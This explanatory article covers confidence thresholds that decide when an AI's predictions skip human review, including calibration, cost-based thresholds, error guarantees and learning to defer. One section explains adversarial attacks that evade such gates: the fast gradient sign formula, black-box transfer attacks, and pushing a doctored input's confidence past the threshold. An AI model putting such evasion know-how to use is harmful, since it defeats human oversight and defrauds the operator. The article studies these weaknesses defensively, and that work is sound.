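# Confidence thresholds for sending AI predictions to human review, and how well they resist manipulation

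## What is a confidence gate, and what is it meant to stop?

A confidence gate is a rule for when an automated system may act on its own prediction. The system gives each prediction a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be right. If the score reaches a set minimum, the threshold, the prediction takes effect without human review. Otherwise, the system withholds the prediction and either gives no answer or passes the case to a human reviewer (escalation). Gates suit work such as document processing, lending and medical diagnosis, where a model can do most of the job but mistakes are serious enough to justify paying a person to check some of it.

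The idea of a confidence gate is nearly seventy years old. For most of that time, engineers used it to catch a machine's accidental errors. More recently, researchers have proposed also using it to catch decisions that somebody has manipulated.

### One claim, from photograph to decision

In this invented example, an insurer's customers send in photographs of damaged cars. A model judges 10,000 of these claims a day and decides whether to pay, pay in part, or refuse. A human review costs 10 euros and a wrong decision costs 200. Reviewing every claim would cost 100,000 euros a day, so the insurer uses a confidence gate to reduce that cost.

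When a photograph arrives, the model computes a raw score for each of the three decisions and predicts the one with the highest score. The system then computes a confidence score for that prediction and compares it with the threshold. At these prices 0.95 is a sensible threshold, because a 5% chance of losing 200 euros has the same expected cost as one review. A claim that scores 0.97 skips review and the customer has an answer within a minute, while a claim that scores 0.93 joins the reviewers' queue.

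In the research literature, "rejection" means that the gate withholds a prediction, whether the prediction was to pay a claim or refuse it. If the model confidently predicts "refuse" for a valid claim, that prediction passes the gate just as a confident "pay" would, and no reviewer sees the claim.

Some systems use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first. If its confidence is low, the system sends the case to a stronger, more expensive model before asking a person to review it.

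The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides a system that can withhold a prediction into two parts, a predictor and a rejector. Some rejectors filter inputs before the predictor sees them, and others are part of the predictor itself. A confidence gate is a dependent rejector in the survey's terms, because it evaluates the predictor's output. A firm can therefore add one to a model it already owns, but the gate depends heavily on the quality of the confidence score.

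### Where the score comes from

For a model that picks one of a fixed set of answers, the usual score is the softmax probability of the top answer. Softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If the raw scores are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of answer $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

and the confidence score is the largest of the $p_i$. Suppose a photograph gets raw scores of 4 for "pay", 1 for "pay in part" and 0.5 for "refuse". The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, so the probabilities are 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. The prediction is "pay" at 0.926, and the claim goes to a reviewer. Now raise the first raw score from 4 to 5 and leave the others alone. The prediction is still "pay", but its probability is now 0.971 and nobody reviews the claim.

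*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes the softmax score as a measure of how far an input lies from the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer would change. It also points out that a confidence score need not be a probability, because separating good predictions from bad ones only requires ranking them in the right order. The insurer also needs its scores to be calibrated, meaning that predictions scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, because it chose its 0.95 threshold on that assumption.

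Softmax divides all the probability among the available answers, so even a photograph of a dog gets percentages for "pay", "pay in part" and "refuse", and the largest can still be high. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, which withholds a prediction because the model cannot tell the answers apart in some region of its inputs, from novelty rejection, which withholds one because the input is too unlike anything in the training data. A low top probability is a natural sign of ambiguity but a much less dependable sign of novelty. Two common refinements average the softmax score, either over several separately trained networks (deep ensembles) or over several runs of one network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

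Language models, which write free text, offer more choices:

- **Token probabilities.** The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Three tokens at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 multiply to 0.94 for the whole answer. Long answers come out low merely for being long, so a system may take the average per token instead, here 0.98. Either way the number measures how predictable the wording is. If the model splits its probability between "42 euros" and "€42", each version scores low although both give the same amount.
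- **A stated percentage.** The operator simply asks the model how sure it is. This is cheap, and Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, an account of Microsoft's document-reading service, warns against it: language models are notoriously overconfident, and one that has misread a value can describe the wrong answer as fluently as the right one.
- **Agreement among repeated samples.** The operator puts the same question ten times with some randomness switched on. If eight answers match, the score is 0.8. Ten runs cost ten times as much, and a model that makes the same mistake every time scores a perfect 1.
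- **A probe on the internal state.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network as it works. Its builders train it on past cases that they have marked right or wrong. They need access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model over the internet usually lacks.

An operator can also do what Microsoft did and train a separate model only to estimate whether the first model's prediction is correct.

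### A gate in commercial use

Azure Content Understanding is a Microsoft service that uses a language model to extract named values, or fields, from documents. For each field, it can return a confidence score between 0 and 1 and the value's location on the page. In *Azure Content Understanding*, Baeke (2026) built a small invoice reader on the service and showed a sample of its output: the invoice number "2026-0147", with a confidence of 0.989 and the coordinates of a box around it.

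Filcik describes how a large insurance organisation used these scores to choose which extracted values its staff should check. Compared with earlier systems, the new one cut the burden of human review by nearly 50% and the time to add a new form by 75%. It also sorted pages into the right document type more than 97% of the time. The team had to learn what the scores meant and calibrate them against representative documents, and Filcik does not credit the results to a single threshold. The link back to the page let reviewers see the evidence beside each value.

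Microsoft's *Best practices for Azure Content Understanding in Foundry Tools* suggests confidence thresholds of at least 0.90 for critical fields such as a total amount, 0.80 for a vendor's name and 0.70 for comments. These figures are only illustrations, and it advises each user to find thresholds by experiment. The *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) tells customers to set thresholds field by field and to recalibrate whenever they switch models. Microsoft saw the quality of the confidence scores drop significantly with the small models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

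A 50% cut in review is a measure of coverage, the share of all cases that the gate accepts. Any firm can raise coverage by lowering its threshold, so the figure means little without the selective risk, which is the error rate among the accepted cases. UiPath, a competing vendor, is less keen on the approach. Its *Training high performing models* calls the correlation between confidence and correctness "fairly weak", notes that wrong values occasionally score above 0.9, and urges customers to rely on business rules wherever they can, with confidence as a last resort. One such rule would check that the lines of an invoice add up to its total.

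### From smudged numerals to adversarial examples

The reject option began with bank cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink, where worn print and electrical noise could make one digit resemble another. His paper, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), derived the confidence gate that makes the fewest errors for a given rate of rejection, which accepts the most likely character only if its share of the total probability reaches a fixed constant. The bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues*, on VisionBib, lists the paper as the first to bring rejection into classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed that in such an optimal system the error rate can be calculated from how often the machine rejects at each threshold.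 Garris and Wilson's *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (1992) compared two ways for a neural network to reject characters. Chow had assumed that the designer knows the statistics of the noise, though he admitted that realistic estimates are hard to get. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, under the name selective classification, asked what trade-off between coverage and risk a learner can guarantee from examples alone. Rejection came into use as a defence later still. Hendrickx and colleagues list deliberately misleading inputs among the reasons for novelty rejection, and the papers they cite for it date from 2017 and 2020.

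### Honest mistakes and manipulated decisions

A gate can work very well against mistakes not caused by manipulation. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of an image classifier tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Without a gate, the classifier is right about 95% of the time. With a threshold that accepts the most confident 80% of the images, the error rate among those falls to about 0.5%. On the test set of 10,000 images, the gate lets through roughly 40 of some 500 errors. It also withholds 2,000 images, about 1,540 of which the classifier had right. The false rejection rate, which is the share of all untampered cases that the gate withholds although the model was right, is therefore about 15%.

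The second job concerns adversarial examples: inputs that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. A simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, shows how little it takes. The attacker computes, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

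$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \, \mathrm{loss}(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $f$ the model, $y$ the correct answer and $\tilde{x}$ the altered image. The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel.

Computing that gradient directly requires white-box access, which is full knowledge of the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, but can still craft the altered image on other models and hope that it fools the target too. Galil and El-Yaniv do this with a group of substitute networks and need only the target's predicted labels. The insurer's claimants would have black-box access at best. They would not see the score or the threshold, but if a payment arrived within a minute, they could tell which side of the threshold the photograph fell on.

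A confidence gate should help against an attacker who stops as soon as the classifier's answer flips. The altered image is then still close to the decision boundary, so its softmax score is likely to be low. Galil and El-Yaniv accept that an attack that fools the classifier may still leave it very uncertain. But a gate-aware attacker, one who knows or assumes that a gate is in place, has good reason to keep altering the image until its score also clears the threshold.

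A confidence gate's good record on honest mistakes does not carry over to deliberate manipulation. The 0.5% error rate was measured on photographs that nobody had chosen with the classifier in mind, and it holds for new photographs only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. Chow's proof has the same limit, because it deals with errors caused by worn print and electrical noise, which do not adapt to the machine reading them. A fraudster looks for the rare photograph that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, and can then keep sending variations of it.

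Suppose the insurer's gate performed as well as the one on CIFAR-10, accepting 8,000 claims a day, with 40 of those decisions wrong at a cost of 8,000 euros. Now suppose 100 claimants send in doctored photographs of undamaged cars. The gate might stop all of them or none, and stopping none would cost the insurer 20,000 euros more than stopping all. The insurer can't tell from its record on honest claims which would happen. It would have to attack its own gate and measure the missed manipulation rate, which is the share of manipulated cases on which the model is wrong and the gate accepts the answer.

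## Where should the threshold be set when nobody is attacking?

If a firm can put a price on a wrong decision and a price on a review, those two prices settle the threshold. Let $c_w$ be the cost of a wrong decision, $c_l$ the cost of a review (the $l$ is for labour) and $p$ the probability that the model's answer is right. Accepting the answer costs nothing when it is right and $c_w$ when it is wrong, which averages out at $(1-p)\,c_w$. Escalating costs $c_l$ every time. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

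$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

At the insurer's prices, the threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) traces this cost model to Chow's 1970 paper. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply it to language models that must either act on a prediction or hand the case to a person. They prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other. A lower threshold accepts some predictions when review would have a lower expected cost, and a higher one sends some cases to review when accepting the prediction would.

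The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75; if it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 0.99. With three possible decisions, the top probability is always at least one third, so if a review cost the insurer more than two thirds as much as an error, or about 133 euros, it should accept every prediction without review.

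Some errors can cost more than others, which is one reason Hendrickx and colleagues give for using several thresholds instead of one. Suppose wrongly refusing a customer costs the insurer 500 euros in complaints and lost business. A "refuse" prediction should then need a confidence of 0.98 to skip review, while "pay" still needs only 0.95.

### When the reviewers make mistakes

The derivation assumes that reviewers are always right, that the model's scores are calibrated, and that every review costs 10 euros, however long the queue is.

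Suppose instead that reviewers are right with probability $q$. A review then costs $c_l$ plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors, $(1-q)\,c_w$. Setting that against $(1-p)\,c_w$ gives a new rule: accept when

$$p > q - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same expression for a cascade, where the second opinion comes from a stronger language model. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and calling it costs 15% as much as an error, the weaker model should keep any finished answer in which its confidence is above 0.75.

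Less reliable reviewers thus call for a lower threshold. If the insurer's reviewers are right 95% of the time, its threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90. In the earlier example, the model judged a photograph "pay" at 0.926, and accepting that prediction has an expected cost of 14.80 euros. Review would cost 10 euros if the reviewer were perfect, but it costs 20 euros on average once the 5% error rate is included, so the insurer does better to accept the prediction.

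### A model that is five points too sure

The assumption about calibration is harder to satisfy. The second theorem in *Act or Escalate?* deals with the simplest way of breaking it, a constant bias $\mu$, so that the model reports $\hat p = p + \mu$ where the true probability is $p$. Comparing $\hat p$ with the threshold $\tau^*$ is the same as comparing $p$ with $\tau^* - \mu$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias, whichever way it points. Their proof takes the derivative of the expected cost with respect to the threshold $\tau$ that the gate in effect applies:

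$$C'(\tau) = f(\tau)\,\big[c_l - (1-\tau)\,c_w\big],$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the density of cases whose true probability is $\tau$. The bracket is negative below $\tau^*$ and positive above it, so moving away from $\tau^*$ in either direction raises the cost, provided there are cases in the range that the threshold moves across.

If the insurer's model is five points overconfident, a claim with a true probability of 0.90 gets a score of 0.95 and skips review. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 claims have true probabilities spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.95. A calibrated gate would send them all to reviewers, at a cost of 10,000 euros. The overconfident gate accepts them all and gets 7.5% wrong, and those 75 errors cost 15,000 euros. The bias therefore costs the insurer 5,000 euros a day. If the model were ten points overconfident and claims were equally dense between 0.85 and 0.90, the daily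 loss would be 20,000 euros, because twice as many claims would wrongly skip review and the average loss on each would double.

Underconfidence by the same five points would cost the insurer far more here. A claim would need a true probability of 1.00 to score 0.95, so almost every claim would go to a reviewer and the insurer would again pay 100,000 euros a day.

Once a constant bias has been measured, it can be corrected by subtracting it from every score. Real biases are less regular. Among the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, even the direction of the bias could change from task to task. Shaikh proves a bound that covers any pattern of miscalibration. If the threshold is the one at which accepting and escalating cost the same, the average extra cost per case is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. For a five-point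 gap at the insurer's prices, the bound is 10 euros a claim. The actual loss in the example was 50 cents a claim, because the gap changes the decision only for claims near the threshold.

Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule, and that confidently wrong answers cause the worst failures. He simulated a cascade in which some of the weaker model's failures had the same confidence signals as its successes. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though the system was making more mistakes.

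Chow's rule is therefore unlikely to be optimal when the probabilities are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) makes this point and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which it tests on remote-sensing images. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer a method that Tortorella published in the same year, which derives the threshold from the costs and from error rates measured on data. The insurer could do something similar by taking a sample of claims whose right answers it knows, adding up the costs of reviews and errors at each possible threshold, and choosing the cheapest, which might be a score of 0.98 or 0.91. The scores would then need to rank the claims well but would no longer need to be calibrated.

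### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A labelled sample can also show what every threshold would do, in the form of a risk-coverage curve. To draw one, sort the cases from most to least confident, accept a growing share from the top, and plot the error rate among the accepted cases against that share. In symbols, let $g(x)$ be 1 if the gate accepts input $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

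$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

The CIFAR-10 figures in the previous section are two points on such a curve, which Galil and El-Yaniv drew for ResNet18, a small image classifier. The error rate falls from about 5% at full coverage to about 0.5% at a coverage of 0.8, so nearly all the errors are in the fifth of the images that the classifier was least sure of. It gets about 23% of those wrong. At the insurer's prices, reviewing those 2,000 images would cost 20,000 euros and prevent errors that would cost 92,000 euros.

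The height of the curve is an average over all accepted cases, whereas the cost rule concerns the last case to get in. The insurer should keep lowering its threshold until the next claim would have a 5% chance of being wrong. By then, the average error rate among accepted claims is lower than 5%, and often much lower, because most of them scored well above the threshold. A manager who takes a threshold of 0.95 to mean that one accepted decision in twenty is wrong has confused the two. In terms of the curve, $\phi R$ is the share of all cases that the gate accepts and the model gets wrong, and the cheapest coverage is the one where

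$$\frac{d(\phi R)}{d\phi} = \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

The curve is also useful for comparing confidence scores. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested two scores on the same network, which classified photographs from ImageNet. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the plain softmax score and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-10, the two curves were almost identical.

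All the curves for one set of predictions meet at full coverage, because the score no longer matters once the gate accepts everything. At lower coverage they can differ greatly. Galil and El-Yaniv work out the worst case for the network EfficientNetB0, in which all its wrong ImageNet answers get higher scores than its right ones. A gate with 22% coverage would then accept only errors, though the network's overall accuracy would be unchanged.

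### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Costs are sometimes hard to estimate, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that disengages. Their method instead lets the user choose a target error rate $r^*$ for accepted cases and a small probability $\delta$ that the true error rate exceeds it. A threshold that gave 0.5% errors on a sample may, by chance, give 1.5% on later cases, so the method uses the binomial distribution to set a safety margin.

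Suppose the gate accepts $n$ cases from a labelled sample and the model got $k$ of them wrong. The bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were higher than $b$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below $\delta$.

Suppose the insurer's target is 1%, with $\delta$ = 0.05. It fixes a threshold in advance, and the gate accepts 1,000 claims from the sample. If four of those decisions are wrong, the bound is 0.91% and the threshold passes. If five are wrong, the bound is 1.05% and the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is only 0.5%. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, and the insurer still needs 299 accepted claims to get under 1%, so a small sample can't certify a strict target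 however well the model does on it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound and sets no separate threshold for any group with fewer than 30 labelled examples. Even with no errors in 30 answers, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 9.5%.

To find a good threshold rather than test a given one, Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm runs a binary search:

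1. Sort the $m$ labelled cases by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and compute the bound.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. If not, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for about $\log_2 m$ steps.

Each extra threshold tested is another chance for one to pass by luck, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ by the number of steps. A sample of 2,000 claims takes 11 steps, each with a $\delta$ of about 0.0045. The gate may then make at most two errors in 1,000 accepted claims, compared with four for a threshold fixed in advance.

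Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with a very strict $\delta$ of 0.001. They used about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1%, the gate accepted 78.6% of the second set, and the classifier erred on 0.92% of those. Coverage was much lower on harder tasks. With a 2% target, it was 84.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 21.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and 25.9% on ImageNet with a stronger network.

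It is risky to choose the lowest confidence threshold whose error rate on the sample looks safe without correcting for the search. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact counterexample to a published method of this kind, Linear Expectation Constraints, in which the true error rate exceeds the target. The error rate does not rise steadily as the threshold is lowered, because each additional right answer accepted reduces it and each wrong one increases it. A search for the lowest safe threshold therefore tends to stop where the sample error rate is low by chance. Their method starts from a threshold that separate data have already shown to be safe, and lets the search go only a limited number of cases beyond it. On three sets of questions for language models, this accepted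 more answers than the starting threshold alone, but it gained little when the starting threshold was only just safe.

### Where the guarantee needs the future to resemble the sample

Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from some distribution $P$, and the error rate it bounds is an average over the same $P$. The binomial formula depends on this because it treats every accepted case, past or future, as independently wrong with the same probability $b$. $P$ can be any distribution, which is why Salem and colleagues call guarantees of this kind distribution-free, but it has to stay the same after the threshold is set.

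The guarantee does not cover a fraudster's photographs, because they do not come from $P$. With a valid guarantee of 1%, up to 80 of the 8,000 honest claims accepted each day may be wrong on average. If the 100 doctored photographs from the earlier example are also accepted, the overall error rate can reach 2.2%, even though the guarantee still holds for the honest claims. A sample ten times as large would tighten the bound for honest claims, but the insurer still couldn't use it to estimate how many doctored photographs get through. The insurer could add known frauds to the sample, but it would then learn only how the gate handles similar frauds in the same proportion.

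A threshold can exceed its error budget even when nobody is attacking. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold for language models answering multiple-choice questions, then changed the mix of question groups. Errors exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for groups and subgroups, two of the three models stayed within budget in all 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions accepted fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. This remedy requires labelled examples from every group in advance, which the operator won't have for an attacker's inputs.

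### When the human is better, and when not

A fixed threshold also assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) drop that assumption and call their method learning to defer. They imagine a model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment and so passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer even though it is unsure. They also prove that the ordinary reject option, which applies a fixed penalty for passing on a case, is equivalent to learning to defer when the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

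For the insurer, this means replacing the constant $q$ with a $q(x)$ that depends on the claim:

$$\text{accept when} \quad p(x) > q(x) - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

Suppose the model is 80% sure about a photograph of hail damage, and reviewers are right about such photographs 75% of the time. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would send the claim to a reviewer, and the insurer would pay 10 euros for a worse answer. Since $q(x)$ can't exceed 1, the new threshold is never above 0.95 at these prices, so a perfect estimate of the reviewers' abilities could only reduce the number of reviews.

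One way to apply the rule is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the human will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead train one network to do both jobs, by giving it an extra output for "defer" beside the possible answers. With $s_y$ for the softmax probability of the right answer $y$, $s_\perp$ for that of deferring, and $m$ for the human's answer, the loss to minimise on each training case is

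$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp .$$

The second term counts only where the human was right, so the network gains nothing by deferring where the human was wrong. A small network can then use its limited capacity on the cases it doesn't defer.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 images, using real human labels to simulate an annotator who was right 95.2% of the time. Their network classified 51.7% of the images and deferred the rest to the annotator, for a combined accuracy of 96.3%. The method with two separate models classified 79.5% of the images and reached a combined accuracy of 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

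The insurer might still choose the separate models, even though they are less accurate. At its prices, errors and reviews would cost about 122,500 euros per 10,000 cases with the joint network and about 118,700 with the separate models, because the joint network sends cases to people more than twice as often. Mozannar and Sontag did not include a cost for reviews in that experiment, although their framework allows it. A network trained with that cost would presumably defer less.

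Learning to defer also needs records of what reviewers decided on cases where somebody has independently established the right answer, and many firms lack these. If the insurer treats its reviewers' decisions as the right answers, the reviewers will appear correct every time, and the rule reverts to a fixed threshold of 0.95.

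## How well does confidence track correctness on ordinary inputs?

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, but a threshold chosen on a labelled sample needs only scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other.

### Ten claims and three ways to score them

Suppose the insurer's model decides ten claims and gets eight right. The insurer tries three methods of scoring the model's confidence. Method A gives every decision 0.80. Method B gives the eight right decisions 0.99 and the two wrong ones 0.96. Method C gives 0.95 to five of the right decisions and 0.65 to the remaining five decisions, three of which are right.

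Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

With confidence bins 0.1 wide, method A's predictions all fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Method B's predictions also fall in one bin, but their average confidence is 0.984 and their accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE is 0.184. Method C's predictions fall in two bins, and confidence differs from accuracy by 0.05 in each, so its ECE is 0.05.

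AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong decision in which the right decision has the higher confidence score, with a tie counting as half. Eight right decisions and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. Method B scores the right decision higher in all 16, and method A gives tied scores in all 16. Method C scores the right decision higher in ten and gives tied scores in six, so its AUROC is 13/16.

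| Method | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | ECE | AUROC | Gate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight at 0.80 | two at 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | accepts nothing |
| B | eight at 0.99 | two at 0.96 | 0.184 | 1.00 | accepts all ten, two of them wrong |
| C | five at 0.95, three at 0.65 | two at 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.81 | accepts five, all right |

A gate needs confidence scores that rank right decisions above wrong ones. With method A, the insurer must either accept all ten claims or review all ten, whatever the threshold. Method B performs very badly at a threshold of 0.95, but at 0.97 the gate accepts the eight right decisions and escalates the two wrong ones.

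ECE also depends on how the claims are grouped into bins. If all ten go into a single bin, method C has an average confidence of 0.80, an accuracy of 0.80 and an ECE of 0. Shaikh treats a high ECE as proof of a problem but thinks a low one proves very little, and recommends the Brier score instead, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score penalises both kinds of fault. On the ten claims, it is 0.16 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.12 for C, so it ranks B last, although B is the best of the three for an insurer that can move its threshold.

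### What temperature scaling can repair

The usual repair for miscalibration is to divide every raw score by one constant, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The photograph with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0.5 had a confidence of 0.926. With $T = 2$ the confidence falls to 0.716, and with $T = 0.5$ it rises to 0.997. Using labelled cases that the model did not train on, the operator chooses the $T$ that maximizes the product of the probabilities given to the correct answers.

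The method leaves the highest raw score the highest, so it cannot reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. It also cannot correct a wrong answer.

Temperature scaling also does little to improve ranking. If there are only two possible answers, changing $T$ shifts all the confidence scores without altering their order, though some cases can swap places when there are three or more. Suppose one claim has raw scores of 2, 0 and −10 and another has 2.7, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$, the second has slightly higher confidence, 0.882 to 0.881. At $T = 2$, the first has higher confidence, 0.730 to 0.659, because raising the temperature lowers confidence more when there are two rival answers than when there is one.

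Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how much such swaps are worth. They trained three image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and compared each one's accuracy at every coverage with that of a perfect ranking. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of all three and left the shortfall in accuracy largely as it was. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most. They also warn against histogram binning, a repair that gives every case in a bin the same score, because it creates ties. (Method A is what it produces with a single bin.)

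The same paper gives a way to test whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the confidence score does, the score is missing information that a gate could use.

### Overconfidence since 2017

Much of the interest in calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). They found that the networks of the day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that miscalibration was getting worse even as error rates fell. Depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalisation (a rescaling step used in training) all affected calibration. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy they tried and often the most effective.

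Those networks classified images and documents. For language models, how well confidence tracks correctness depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for the probability that their answers were right. The stated probabilities averaged 88%, but the models were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easier science questions and reading comprehension.

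To vary only the difficulty, the researchers had the models predict the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and estimate the probability that the prediction was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

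A temperature fitted to a mixture of easy and hard claims can leave the model overconfident on the hard ones, where most of the errors are. Those errors may then pass the confidence threshold and skip human review.

Models also differ a great deal in how well their confidence tracks correctness. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time earns a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Opus was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. Google's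 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several of the models that beat it.

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) reports a similar spread on office work. Two leading models extracted facts from police reports of car crashes, 2,465 items in all, and one model's calibration error was roughly ten times the other's. This supports Microsoft's advice to recalibrate after every change of model.

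Some measured overconfidence comes from errors in the answer key, which cause confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. *HLE-Verified* (2026) later corrected faulty questions and answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points overall and from 74 to 45 on the revised questions alone. An insurer would have the same problem on a smaller scale if it calibrated its scores against its reviewers' mistaken decisions.

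In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used an approach close to method B. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it expected to settle and state its chance of success on each. Over the 87 valid conjectures, the stated chances averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine. The stated chances still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could reasonably start with those 17, even though the percentages were much too high. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and predicting success before starting is probably harder than judging a finished answer.

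### Eight models decide when to ask a person

Some systems use no numerical score and let the language model choose whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice when predicting decisions people had already made: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a side check.

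In each trial, the model first made a prediction, usually with a hint about how reliable a simple rule was, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They then fit a line to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

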